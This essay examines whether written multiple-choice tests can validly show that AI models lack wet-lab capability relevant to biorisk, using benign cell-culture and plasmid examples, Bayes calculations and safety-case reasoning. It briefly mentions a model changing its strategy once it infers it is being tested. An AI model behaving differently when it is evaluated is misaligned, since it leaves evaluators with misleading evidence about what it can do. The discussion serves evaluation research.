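# Multiple-choice tests as proxies for laboratory capability, and when they are valid

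## Laboratory capability and the written tests that stand in for it

In AI safety, a proxy test is a cheaper or safer test that evaluators use as evidence about a task they cannot easily observe. Developers want to know whether a language model could help someone do physical work in biology or chemistry in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments rather than computer work), and they usually judge this by the model's score on written questions, often multiple-choice. The real task is the laboratory work itself, for example a novice completing a multi-step procedure with a model's help. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), written for the research organization Epoch AI, examined the biological risk tests in developers' most recent model reports. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's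 and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

### An ordinary laboratory job

Many biologists keep a cell line, a population of animal or human cells that keeps dividing in plastic flasks. Before the cells crowd the floor of a flask, biologists have to move some of them into a fresh one, a step called a passage. If the cells stick to the plastic, they wash them, loosen them with an enzyme (usually trypsin), stop the enzyme, and transfer a measured amount into new medium, the liquid that feeds the cells. Keeping a line alive through several passages takes a few weeks, and beginners learn to do it.

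Maintaining a cell line takes knowledge, planning and practical skill. *A Beginner's Guide to Cell Culture* (Weiskirchen, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard media contain no growth factors, so most people add animal serum, commonly at 5–20% by volume. The *UKCCCR Guidelines for the Use of Cell Lines in Cancer Research* advise against growing a line for more than three months or ten passages, whichever comes first, before going back to frozen stock, so somebody must have frozen some at the start. The person also has to choose materials that suit the cells, handle the cells without contaminating or damaging them, judge by eye how they are doing, and fix the problem when they stop growing.

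A written question tests knowledge, planning and the choice of materials fairly well, because the right answers are in print and a model either produces them or does not. It does not test handwork. It partly tests the ability to judge the state of a culture, which even experienced people do inconsistently. Researchers go by confluency, the percentage of the surface that cells cover. *Automated Method for the Rapid and Precise Estimation of Adherent Cell Culture* reports a survey of 14 experienced cell culture researchers, whose estimates varied by 9.5% between researchers and by 6.8% when the same researcher judged again.

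These differences of eye and hand affect results. *Open-source cell culture automation system with integrated cell counting* (Courville, Vaid and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that passages cells in 96-well plates and compares it with people doing the same job. On average, cell density varied 54% less from well to well in the robot's plates. In the group's imaging pipeline, 92% of the selected sites on robot-seeded plates were usable, compared with 52% on the better of two hand-seeded plates. The imaging comparison included only two hand-seeded plates, and the group was testing its own machine. Still, the people who seeded those plates knew the procedure, and no written question about it would have predicted the gap.

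Much of what separates a practised laboratory worker from a well-read one is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down, including manual skill and judgement learned by practice. Ho and Berg think multiple-choice tests generally miss the physical part of this knowledge, which people acquire by doing. They also think sceptics may overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it well above the other obstacles, and because some of it is judgement about what went wrong, which a good question can partly test.

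Teachers of medicine have long had the same problem with students. Miller's pyramid, a common scheme in medical education, runs from *knows* through *knows how* and *shows how* to *does*, which means performance in real practice. *The Use of Micro-Credentials in Health Professions Education*, a review of short training courses, sorted the courses' final assessments by this scheme. Most were at *knows* or *knows how*. A quarter of the papers described something higher, such as a simulation, and none described an assessment at *does*.

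### What "laboratory capability" can mean

People use "laboratory capability" to mean at least three things about a model: that it can answer questions about laboratory work, that it can guide a person through the work, or that it can run the equipment itself.

A written test most directly measures whether a model knows the answer. To guide a person, the model must also work out what a confused beginner is really asking, get the relevant observation from them, and say something they can act on. How much the guidance helps also depends on the beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies.

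The usual measure of guidance is uplift, how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without the model still have web search and other ordinary tools. Suppose 10 novices in 100 keep a cell line alive using the web, and 30 in 100 do so with a model as well. Then U is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning of its own: the model has made possible something that these people could not do before. They also recommend testing the model alone on the same task, so that a study can tell people working productively with a model from people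 merely passing on its output.

A model that can run laboratory equipment does not depend on a novice's manual skill. With the robot that Courville and colleagues built, an operator fills in a form, loads the plates and starts a fixed program, without needing a language model. Chan and colleagues describe a more autonomous system, BioMARS, whose agents use language and vision models to write the protocol, turn it into instructions for a two-armed robot and check for procedural errors. It has passaged cells with results comparable to manual work. A model with the right hardware can therefore already replace manual work in this task, but few people have such hardware, and success at cell culture does not guarantee success at other procedures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, puts evaluations of whether a system can carry out the steps independently in a separate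 category from tests of knowledge.

A release decision usually concerns the guidance a model can give people. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, the relevant threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.) OpenAI's commitment, as Vaccaro and colleagues quote it, is to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", where "counterfactual" means beyond what they would have had anyway. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks.

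Both thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help, but the usual evidence comes from a model answering written questions on its own. How well this evidence shows whether a threshold has been met depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure.

### Why evaluators use written tests anyway

The direct way to find out whether a model can guide a novice is to recruit novices, give some of them the model and see who succeeds. Anyone with a laboratory and enough money can run such a trial for cell culture, but running one for the work that worries developers would be irresponsible. Vaccaro and colleagues point to the ethical and security problems of having people attempt a dangerous task to measure it, and conclude that researchers should rely on safer tasks that resemble it. A laboratory trial with harmless procedures is therefore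 also a proxy, though a closer one than a written test. Written questions that stay close to a real threat may have to remain private, so few outsiders can check them.

Another reason is that large studies with human participants take months to plan, run and analyse, so developers may release a new model before the results on the old one are in. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI models that work with tools, includes fast scoring among its design principles because new models arrive quickly and marking by hand is slow.

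Benchmarks are also much cheaper than laboratory studies. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can run on any model) costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on each new model costs a fraction of that. A well-powered uplift study, one with enough participants to detect an effect of the size that matters, costs millions. SecureBio builds such benchmarks, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it grants that a good laboratory study is stronger evidence. It argues that researchers might manage such a study once a year but could not repeat it for every release. A cheaper study, with a handful of volunteers in a rented laboratory, yields little more than anecdote. A study that is too small, or that gives people too little time, can find no effect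 even if one exists.

### One question in several forms

The simplest format is the single-answer question, in which the model picks one option from a short list. Here is an invented example from cell culture.

> A researcher has kept a human cell line going for eight weeks in medium that contains penicillin and streptomycin. For the last two weeks the cells have grown slightly more slowly than before. The medium is clear, and an ordinary light microscope shows nothing unusual. Which kind of contamination best fits these observations?
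>
> (A) yeast
> (B) mould
> (C) mycoplasma
> (D) a rod-shaped bacterium such as *E. coli*

The answer is C. Mycoplasmas are very small bacteria without a cell wall. According to Weiskirchen and colleagues, they resist penicillin and streptomycin, do not cloud the medium, and are too small to identify under a standard microscope.

A multiple-response question has several statements, and the grader marks it correct only if the model selects every true statement and no false one. With the same opening description, it might run:

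> Select every true statement.
>
> (1) Clear medium shows that the culture is free of mycoplasma.
> (2) The penicillin would have killed any mycoplasma.
> (3) The researcher should keep this flask away from other cultures until a test result is in.
> (4) Many passages can by themselves change how fast a cell line grows.
> (5) Leaving the cells too long in trypsin at each passage could also explain the slower growth.

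Statements 3, 4 and 5 are true. A model that has only learned to associate "slow growth, clear medium" with "mycoplasma" can get the single-answer version right and still fail this one, which is also much harder to guess correctly.

In an open-ended question the options disappear:

> What could explain the slower growth, what should the researcher check first, and what should happen to the flask in the meantime?

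A human expert or a second model then compares the reply with a list of points: suspect mycoplasma, isolate the flask, run a specific test, look up the passage number, review the handling. The model now has to think of mycoplasma unprompted, which is closer to the real difficulty because the change in growth is often so slight that laboratories miss the contamination. Marking these replies is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

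Even the open-ended version gives the model observations that a novice at the bench would not have. Whoever wrote the description has already noticed that growth slowed, checked that the medium was clear and looked down the microscope. A novice who never noticed the change would have nothing to ask the model about. Some tests include photographs, so the model has to do part of the observing itself, but somebody still chose what to photograph.

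An agentic task has the model carry out a series of steps with tools such as web search, code or laboratory software. *ABC-Bench* defends this format by arguing that people now rarely use language models without such tools. An agentic version of the cell culture question might supply cell counts for each well of a plate and require a working script for a pipetting robot. Grading could be automated with software like that of Courville and colleagues, which simulates a robot script and checks the final volumes and mixtures before the robot moves any liquid. A pass would show that the model can plan and program the transfer, but not whether the cells would survive it.

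### Rule-out and rule-in

Evaluators draw two kinds of conclusions from scores on these tests. A rule-out uses a low score to conclude that a model lacks a capability, and a rule-in uses a high score to conclude that a model has it. The terms come from medicine, where students learn the mnemonic SNOUT: a sensitive test, when negative, rules out the disease. For a proxy test, sensitivity is the probability that a model that can do the real task passes the test. If that probability is close to one, a capable model would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence of incapacity. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* emphasizes a known weakness of relying on sensitivity in medicine. Sensitivity is the chance that someone with the disease tests positive, but the doctor wants the chance that a patient who tests negative is healthy, which also depends on how common the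 disease is. Similarly, a low score should reassure evaluators less when they already had good reason to think the model capable.

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks laboratory capability than a high score is that the model has it. A model that answers the single-answer question above with "yeast", and makes equally serious mistakes across a hundred similar questions, is unlikely to be able to talk a beginner through rescuing a sick culture. A model that gets all hundred right might be an excellent guide, or it might know the literature and still be unable to help someone who cannot describe what they see. Ho and Berg reach a similar view of biological risk, where poor performance on the benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but good performance is highly ambiguous. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the founding document of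 a group that the Nuclear Threat Initiative convenes with Concordia AI, observes that higher knowledge scores may mean little if materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory capacity remain the limiting factor.

A low score can also mislead. The model may have refused to answer, or the evaluators may have done too little elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. NTI accepts a low score as ruling out a capability only when the test was sensitive to that capability and the elicitation was adequate. A fuller list has five conditions: necessity, no substitute, full effort, measured margin and currency. When these conditions are not met, the result is false reassurance, the conclusion that a model lacks a capability it has. SecureBio counts rule-outs among the main uses of benchmarks, but warns that in this field a mistaken rule-out is far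 more harmful than a false alarm.

Ruling out laboratory capability also requires a test that models still fail. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 most of the publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk were saturated, meaning that most current models score near the top and the tests no longer separate them.

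## When failing an easier test shows that a model lacks the capability

If everyone who can do the real task can also pass a test, then failing the test rules out the ability to do the task. For example, anyone who can talk a beginner through a month of cell culture knows that cells need fresh medium. If a question describes cells that have sat in the same medium for two weeks, and a model cannot pick "replace the medium" from four options, the model will not be a useful guide for the beginner.

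The inference is valid by contraposition, so any doubt falls on the premise that everyone who can do the real task can also pass the proxy, and especially on the word "everyone". In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to state and defend this premise openly. A way of doing the real task that the evaluators did not think of, and that does not require the skills the proxy tests, would make the premise false. In practice, evaluators can show at most that nearly everyone who can do the real task passes the proxy, and the proportion who pass is the test's sensitivity.

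### From a low score to a claim about risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. For the harmless job of keeping a cell line alive, they would look like this:

1. Specify a risk metric, a number for the outcome that matters. Here it could be the share of beginners who keep a line alive for four weeks with the model's help.
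2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the real one or contains easier parts of it, such as 100 written questions on feeding, passaging and contamination.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on those questions.
4. Extrapolate from the score to an upper limit on the risk metric.

The last step, connecting the score to whether the model could help beginners, is the easiest to skip. A score of 30 out of 100 doesn't show that a model could not help them unless there is a reason to think that a score that low rules it out.

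Developers use this reasoning in safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if it is deployed in a particular setting. The simplest kind is the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team (people who play the part of attackers) works out how someone could cause harm with the system and designs proxy tasks that the system would have to manage first. The system then has to fail those tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning extra training aimed at them. The developer also has to argue that the fine-tuning brings out what the system can do, that the system will stay incapable while people use it, and that the red team finds strategies about as well as real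 attackers would. For biological misuse, the illustrative proxy in *Safety Cases* is a set of questions with a mark of 50%, so a written test is a standard case of the argument.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly scalable. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the capabilities in question, and an honest test would then not show the failure that the argument depends on. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) likewise expected developers to start with inability arguments and to rely on safeguards once systems became more dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that inability arguments would fail within a year. These arguments remain useful for smaller models and for tasks that even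 the strongest models still fail.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks, and much of its structure carries over to the laboratory. It advises developers to begin with the "easiest" risk models, the scenarios that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It counts a proxy as adequate if failing it implies that the scenario is of no concern. It also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might not hold despite the evidence for it. One that matters a great deal when ruling out a capability is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly on. Almost any model will fail a test that is hard enough, so a failure means little unless someone has shown that the test is easier than the real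 task in the relevant respects.

### Five conditions

Barnett and Thiergart ask for a valid proxy and adequate elicitation, and Clymer and colleagues add that the system must stay incapable during use. Laboratory guidance calls for two more requirements, because a person with other sources of help does the physical work, and because a score on a written test is a count that varies by luck. Together they make five conditions for treating a failure as a rule-out:

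- Necessity: the real task requires the tested skill.
- No substitute: the user cannot get the missing piece from a search, a kit or a colleague.
- Full effort: the test drew out the model's best performance.
- Measured margin: the score lies below a sensible pass mark by more than chance would explain.
- Currency: the tested system is the one people will use, with the tools it will have.

Laboratory work often doesn't require the skill a test measures, because people at the bench use methods other than the textbook ones tested. Suppose a model gets questions wrong about counting cells under the microscope and calculating the number per millilitre. Many people who keep cell lines do not count at every passage. They move a fixed fraction of the cells, say a quarter, into each new flask and go by how full the flask looks. The model could guide a beginner through that method without doing the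 calculation it got wrong.

Sometimes the job requires a skill that the model does not have to supply. Anyone who maintains a cell line eventually has to check it for mycoplasma, so a question about how to run the check concerns a necessary step. But companies sell detection kits with printed instructions. A beginner with a kit can follow those, and a model that fails the question may still be a good guide to everything the instructions leave out. Necessity holds here, but the no-substitute condition fails.

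*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of software agents that operate phones, shows how a test can fail to draw out a model's full effort. Removing the screenshots from 200 cases raised the average rate at which agents failed to do anything useful from 35.3% to 77.0%. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the agents looked safer even though the models were the same and only had less information. A laboratory test can understate a model's capability in the same way if it shows the model a blurred photograph of a culture or cuts its answer short. Filters outside the model can also have this effect. The evaluation framework *FUSE* (2026) reports that silent filtering by model providers ranged from 0% to 78.6%, which makes it hard to distinguish what the model would have answered from what the provider let through.

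A model can score just below the pass mark by chance. On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 12, a model that answers 60% of such questions correctly in the long run is exactly at the mark, yet it would score 11 or lower about 40% of the time. A score of 11 therefore hardly distinguishes a model just below the mark from one at it or slightly above. A score of 6 would be much stronger evidence that a model is below the mark, because a model at the mark would score that low less than 1% of the time.

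Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system progressively easier versions of the task until it succeeds, and they call the difference in difficulty between that version and the original a "margin of safety". A model that cannot explain why a culture is dying, even when the question states that the incubator was off all night, is far from being able to diagnose a subtle contamination. If a model fails only the hardest version, a better prompt might be enough for it to succeed.

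A test result becomes outdated when the system changes after the test. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model cannot help with sick cultures, because it accepts only text and beginners describe their cells badly. In April the developer adds image input and beginners start sending photographs, so the March result describes a version that nobody uses anymore. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for such changes. It includes one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work), and another for further training. Once those buffers are used up, the developer has to prepare a new case. Redwood Research recommends re-running evaluations as conditions change, which works only while the developer keeps control of the software.

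A specialized version of a model can be more capable than the general one. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* criticizes developers for not testing versions trained to be as strong as possible in one dangerous ability. When it was published, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited evidence that it had done so. If users can get or make a specialized version, the general model's failure doesn't show that the capability is out of their reach, because the test neither made a full effort to draw it out nor covered the versions now available to them.

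### What a failure is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change an evaluator's mind. Write C for "the model can do the real task" and F for "the model fails the test". Then

P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) / [P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × P(not C)].

P(C) is the prior, the evaluator's probability before the test that the model has the capability. P(F | C) is the probability that a capable model fails, which is one minus the test's sensitivity. P(F | not C) is the probability that an incapable model fails.

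If 200 of 1,000 models like the one under test are capable, the prior probability of capability is 20%. If 95% of capable models pass the test (its sensitivity) and 90% of incapable models fail it, then 10 of the 200 capable models fail, along with 720 of the 800 incapable ones. Of the 730 models that fail, 10 are capable, so a failure lowers the probability that the model under test is capable from 20% to about 1.4%.

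If the sensitivity is instead 60% and everything else stays the same, 80 capable models fail, making up 10% of the 800 failures. The evaluator sees the same score in both cases, but the chance that a failing model is capable is now about seven times as high.

On the original test, 190 capable models and 80 incapable ones pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is capable from the evaluator's initial 20% to 70%. As developers train on more of the literature, models that could not guide anyone learn to answer the questions. Once 70% of incapable models pass, 560 of them pass along with the 190 capable ones, and a pass raises the chance only to 25%.

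| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that fail | Chance of capability after a failure | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90% | 1.4% | 70% |
| Less sensitive | 60% | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| Close to saturated | 95% | 30% | 4% | 25% |

The bottom row shows why people still use easy tests to rule out a capability. Passing the nearly saturated test means very little, but failing it still lowers the chance that a model has the capability from 20% to 4%. But fewer and fewer models fail. As *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes, developers then move on to a harder test, and people argue again about what a pass means.

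Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to attempts to draw harmful output from a model. When an attempt fails, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the success rate if the model is dangerous and q₀ is the rate if it is not. For the original test above, with passes in place of harmful outputs, the ratio is 0.05/0.9, or one eighteenth. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is one and the result provides no evidence, however high the rates are. The same is true of a test that every model fails by refusing to answer, because both pass rates are zero.

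More testing does not always help. Suppose a model fails two tests, each as good as the original. If the tests err independently, the chance that the model has the capability drops to about 0.08%. But if a capable model that fails one would also fail the other, because both use the same format or trigger the same refusal, the chance stays close to 1.4%. Kaur makes a similar point about a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. That strategy affects every result the evaluators then see, which limits how much evidence further trials can add.

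The calculation also shows that a rule-out can be weak even when there are fairly good reasons to believe each of the five conditions. Goemans and colleagues note that their safety case treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest giving the claims probabilities instead. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent, the probability that all five hold is only 59%. Suppose, pessimistically, that the test is worthless if any condition does not hold, with capable models failing as often as incapable ones. The effective sensitivity then drops from 95% to about 60%, and a model that fails the test still has a 10% chance of being capable, as in the second row of the table. If the evaluator is 99% sure of each condition, that chance falls to 2.5%.

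The result also depends on the prior. If the evaluator had started with a 50% probability that the model has the capability, perhaps because a similar model had already helped beginners in a laboratory, a failure on the original test would lower it to 5%.

### What "clearly easier" has to mean

A multiple-choice question about cell culture seems easier than doing cell culture, because it takes a minute, needs no manual skill, and includes the right answer among the options. *FUSE* notes that picking an answer from a list overstates what a model can recall without one. A model that fails when given the options would probably do no better without them, so its failure supports ruling out the capability.

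In other respects the written test is harder than lab work. The model usually gets one attempt, with no feedback and no colleague to ask, while people in a lab can try things and see what happens. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* quotes a molecular biologist who compares a new protocol to a recipe that may take a few tries to get working, because every kitchen is a little different. Suppose a model names the real cause of a sick culture on its first guess only 30% of the time. On a test with one attempt per question, it scores 30% and fails. If the beginner can try each suggestion on a spare flask and report back, and each new guess has the same 30% chance, the model will find the cause within four guesses 76% of the time. Whether this is realistic depends on how long each try takes and whether the cells survive it, which a single-attempt score doesn't measure.

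Unequal access to tools can also make a test harder for a model. The same essay describes a 2024 test by the research organization FutureHouse, in which models had to work out what had gone wrong with a laboratory protocol. They did much worse than PhD-level researchers. The essay first presents this as reassuring, but a footnote adds that the human participants could use tools and the models could not. The gap therefore reflected differences in both ability and tools, and models with web search might have done a lot better.

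A test can be easier than a task on average and still be useless for ruling out the ability to do that task. Suppose 1,000 people take a written test on the theory of cell culture. Seven hundred pass, but only 100 can actually keep a cell line going, so by pass rates the test is far easier than the job. However, 40 of those 100 learned by working alongside someone, and they fail the test. Of the 300 people who fail, 40 (13%) can do the job, compared with 10% of the whole group, so someone who fails the easier test is slightly more likely than average to be able to do the job.

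"Easier" therefore has to mean that people who can do the real task also pass the test. Evaluators can check this by giving the test to people who do the work well and seeing how many pass. Goemans and colleagues similarly say that evaluators should set thresholds by measuring how people at different skill levels do on the tasks. If a fifth of competent cell culture workers fail, the test's sensitivity among people is 80%, and evaluators should not assume it is 95% for models. This check is incomplete because models have different strengths and weaknesses from people. A model might miscount the dots in a picture that any technician could count, yet explain very well what to do about a contaminated flask. Measuring sensitivity in models directly would require models already known to be capable, and only trials of the real task can identify those.

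One feature of laboratory work makes a rule-out easier to defend. A long procedure is a chain of steps, and the whole succeeds only if every necessary step does. Whatever the relation between the steps,

P(whole procedure succeeds) ≤ the smallest P(step succeeds).

If a job has five necessary steps, and the model's guidance gets people through four of them 95% of the time but through the fifth only 10% of the time, the whole job cannot succeed more than 10% of the time. To rule out the capability, evaluators only have to find one necessary step at which the model's guidance almost always fails, whereas ruling it in requires success at every step. Any necessary step is easier than the whole job in the required sense, because nobody can do the job without completing that step.

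A human partner weakens the argument by filling gaps in the model's ability. Suppose the model helps people complete the hard step 10% of the time, but 80% of those it fails to help find the answer in a manual or from a colleague. The step now succeeds 82% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.2), so the upper limit on success at the whole job rises from 10% to 82%, even though the model's score on questions about that step has not changed. The partner can also teach the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that a system which barely fails at every component skill might reach the required level through in-context learning, by picking up what it needs from material in the conversation. For example, a beginner might paste the leaflet from a kit into the chat.

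Written tests are best at measuring published knowledge, which is also what a user can most easily find without the model. Failing a test is a more convincing reason to rule out a capability when the questions cover a step where the user would also be stuck, such as deciding which of several plausible faults fits a confusing set of observations. Such questions are harder to write and mark.

### Whether testing can show absence at all

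Some researchers think that failing an easier test can never show that a model lacks a capability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations establish lower bounds on capabilities, not upper ones. When a model fails a task, somebody might still find a better way to elicit the capability, and there is no principled method for telling when evaluators have found the best one. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws on a computer security benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them with several. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues formally that tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model lacks an ability unless the evaluator assumes that the model is cooperating.

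The objection is correct about proof, but a rule-out requires only that the probability of capability be low enough for the decision at hand, under assumptions that the evaluator has written down and other people can challenge. Clymer and colleagues define safety cases in these terms, with 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during the period of use. People also accept some conclusions about absence without proof. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it would take a very strange argument to show that it might have an undetected ability to give excellent laboratory instruction.

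Showing that a model is very unlikely to be capable requires a very sensitive test, though. With the 20% prior and the 90% failure rate from the Bayes example, getting the chance of capability below 0.1% would take a sensitivity above 99.6%. No one can claim that sensitivity for a written test when there are even small doubts about elicitation or substitutes. If there is a 1.4% chance that a model is capable, the chance of catastrophe is lower, because somebody would also have to attempt the harmful task and get everything else right. How low the chance of capability has to be depends on the consequences of being wrong.

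The reply is more persuasive for misuse than for systems that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, with misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can draw out of a model. Evaluators therefore have to be better at drawing these out than the people they are worried about, which is demanding but possible in principle. Redwood Research compares the labour and skill on each side. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more expertise than all the lone attackers it stands in for, and it can read the same published methods. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met the standard, and thought it extremely likely that those evaluations missed important threats or drew out too little of what models could do. They also note that if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or the developer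 publishes them, attackers are in nearly the same position as the evaluators. The developer can then no longer stop people from improving the model or withdraw it if they succeed.

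## Matching biology tests to the steps of laboratory work

To rule out a capability, an evaluator needs a test of a step that every route to the goal includes and that the user cannot complete without the model. To find such a step, the evaluator lists the steps of the job, marks those where the user would depend on the model, and records which of these have a test and which do not.

Several of the main biology tests cover genetic engineering, which keeping a cell line does not involve, so this section uses a different beginner's task as its example. In many schools, students make harmless laboratory bacteria glow green. They give the bacteria a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, which carries one gene for a fluorescent protein and another for resistance to an antibiotic. Then they spread the bacteria on plates that contain the antibiotic. Only bacteria with the plasmid survive, and by the next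 day they form glowing colonies.

An evaluator's worksheet for a beginner who tries this with a model's help might look like this:

| Step | Where else the beginner could get it | Does the beginner need the model? | What a written test can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a plasmid with the right genes | Suppliers sell ready-made ones | Only for a new design | Plan a design, predict what it will do |
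| Have bacteria, plates and equipment | Teaching kits, a school laboratory | No | Very little |
| Have a protocol that fits those materials | Published protocols, though they may not fit | Sometimes | Find an error, adapt a step |
| Move the plasmid into the bacteria | Practice, a demonstration | The model can describe it but not do it | Nothing about handling |
| Read the plates | Example photographs, a colleague | Often | Interpret a photograph or description |
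| Work out why nothing glows | A colleague | Usually | Diagnose the fault |

The second column depends on the user. A student can ask the teacher why nothing glows, but someone working alone cannot, and someone with something to hide may not want to. Evaluators have to fill in the column for the people they are worried about rather than for the average biologist.

It also helps to write each step as an outcome rather than a method. Everyone who does this job needs a plasmid with the right genes, but a beginner who has a ready-made one doesn't have to build it. If the worksheet listed "join the gene to the plasmid", a model that could not explain the joining would seem to fail a necessary step, even though this beginner skips it. A rule-out for this beginner would have to rest on the last two rows.

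### Background knowledge

Evaluators often begin by testing whether the model knows the subject, which is not itself a step of laboratory work. A common test for this is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. An early version of the full benchmark had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The published version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, according to Ho and Berg.

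The group drew up its own worksheet for the development of a biological weapon, running from planning, through a repeating cycle of design, building, testing and learning, to release. Academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge close to each stage, and at least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The group removed whatever the experts considered sensitive, so the public questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. One question might be which kind of assay measures a given property of a virus. This caution also left some stages less well covered than others.

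Li and colleagues tested two open models on both the public biology questions and 122 sensitive ones that they had withheld. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets, which supports using the public set in place of the withheld one. But both sets consist of multiple-choice questions about knowledge, so the comparison provides no evidence about laboratory work.

WMDP is also meant to help researchers develop unlearning, a kind of training that removes a body of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Ho and Berg think this may be why many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory tasks.

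Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The claim about high scores is hard to dispute, but the claim about low scores is weaker. WMDP-Bio does poorly on the necessity condition because people can follow a protocol without knowing most of the facts around it. For example, few of the students who make bacteria glow could say how the fluorescent protein produces light.

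The test also does poorly on the no-substitute condition. Its questions draw on published papers, and Li and colleagues describe some of the material as "knowledge that a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". A user or a model with web search can look that material up.

A very low score would still be informative, mainly because it would indicate that the model is weak in general. Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, already scored 65.5% on the biology questions in the early version, where guessing gives 25%. A current model that scored close to 25% would be unusual, unless its developer had put it through unlearning. In the group's experiments, unlearning lowered the score of Yi-34B, a larger open model, from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions, but only from 72.9% to 69.0% on a broad test of general knowledge. The 30.9% score shows that the unlearning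 worked on these questions, but not that the knowledge is out of a user's reach, because the user can still find the papers, and anyone who has the model's weights can train it further. When the group further trained another model after unlearning, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered.

### Planning the experiment

LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse published in 2024, comes closer to biologists' daily work. Its parts include searching the literature, reading figures, handling DNA sequences, troubleshooting protocols, and planning cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA. The multiple-choice questions in the cloning part, Cloning Scenarios, each cover one narrow aspect of a situation from a real project. In a harmless example, the test-taker might see where various enzymes cut a plasmid and have to choose the enzyme that would let a researcher insert a fluorescent gene without destroying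 the plasmid's resistance gene.

A model that can't pick the right enzyme from a list is unlikely to design a new plasmid on its own. The necessity condition holds only when a project needs a new design, and the beginner with the ready-made plasmid doesn't need one. Even when the condition holds, a user who can operate the software biologists use to track sequences and cutting sites depends less on the model.

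*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now score above the human level on Cloning Scenarios, though it repeats an earlier warning about how that level was obtained. Several other parts of LAB-Bench were also close to saturation. LAB-Bench's developers had also made allowances for the models of 2024. They used multiple choice because it was easy to grade, typed DNA sequences into the prompt because models could not open files, and showed figures without the papers they came from.

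LABBench2 drops most of these concessions. It has more than 1,900 tasks in much the same categories, with new ones on patents, clinical trials and the quality of published studies. Models generally have to write their answers, and many tasks require them to find the right paper, read all of it, or open a sequence file. CloningQA, which replaces Cloning Scenarios, requires a complete plan with every piece of DNA, enzyme and step. A program simulates the plan to check whether it would produce the right molecule.

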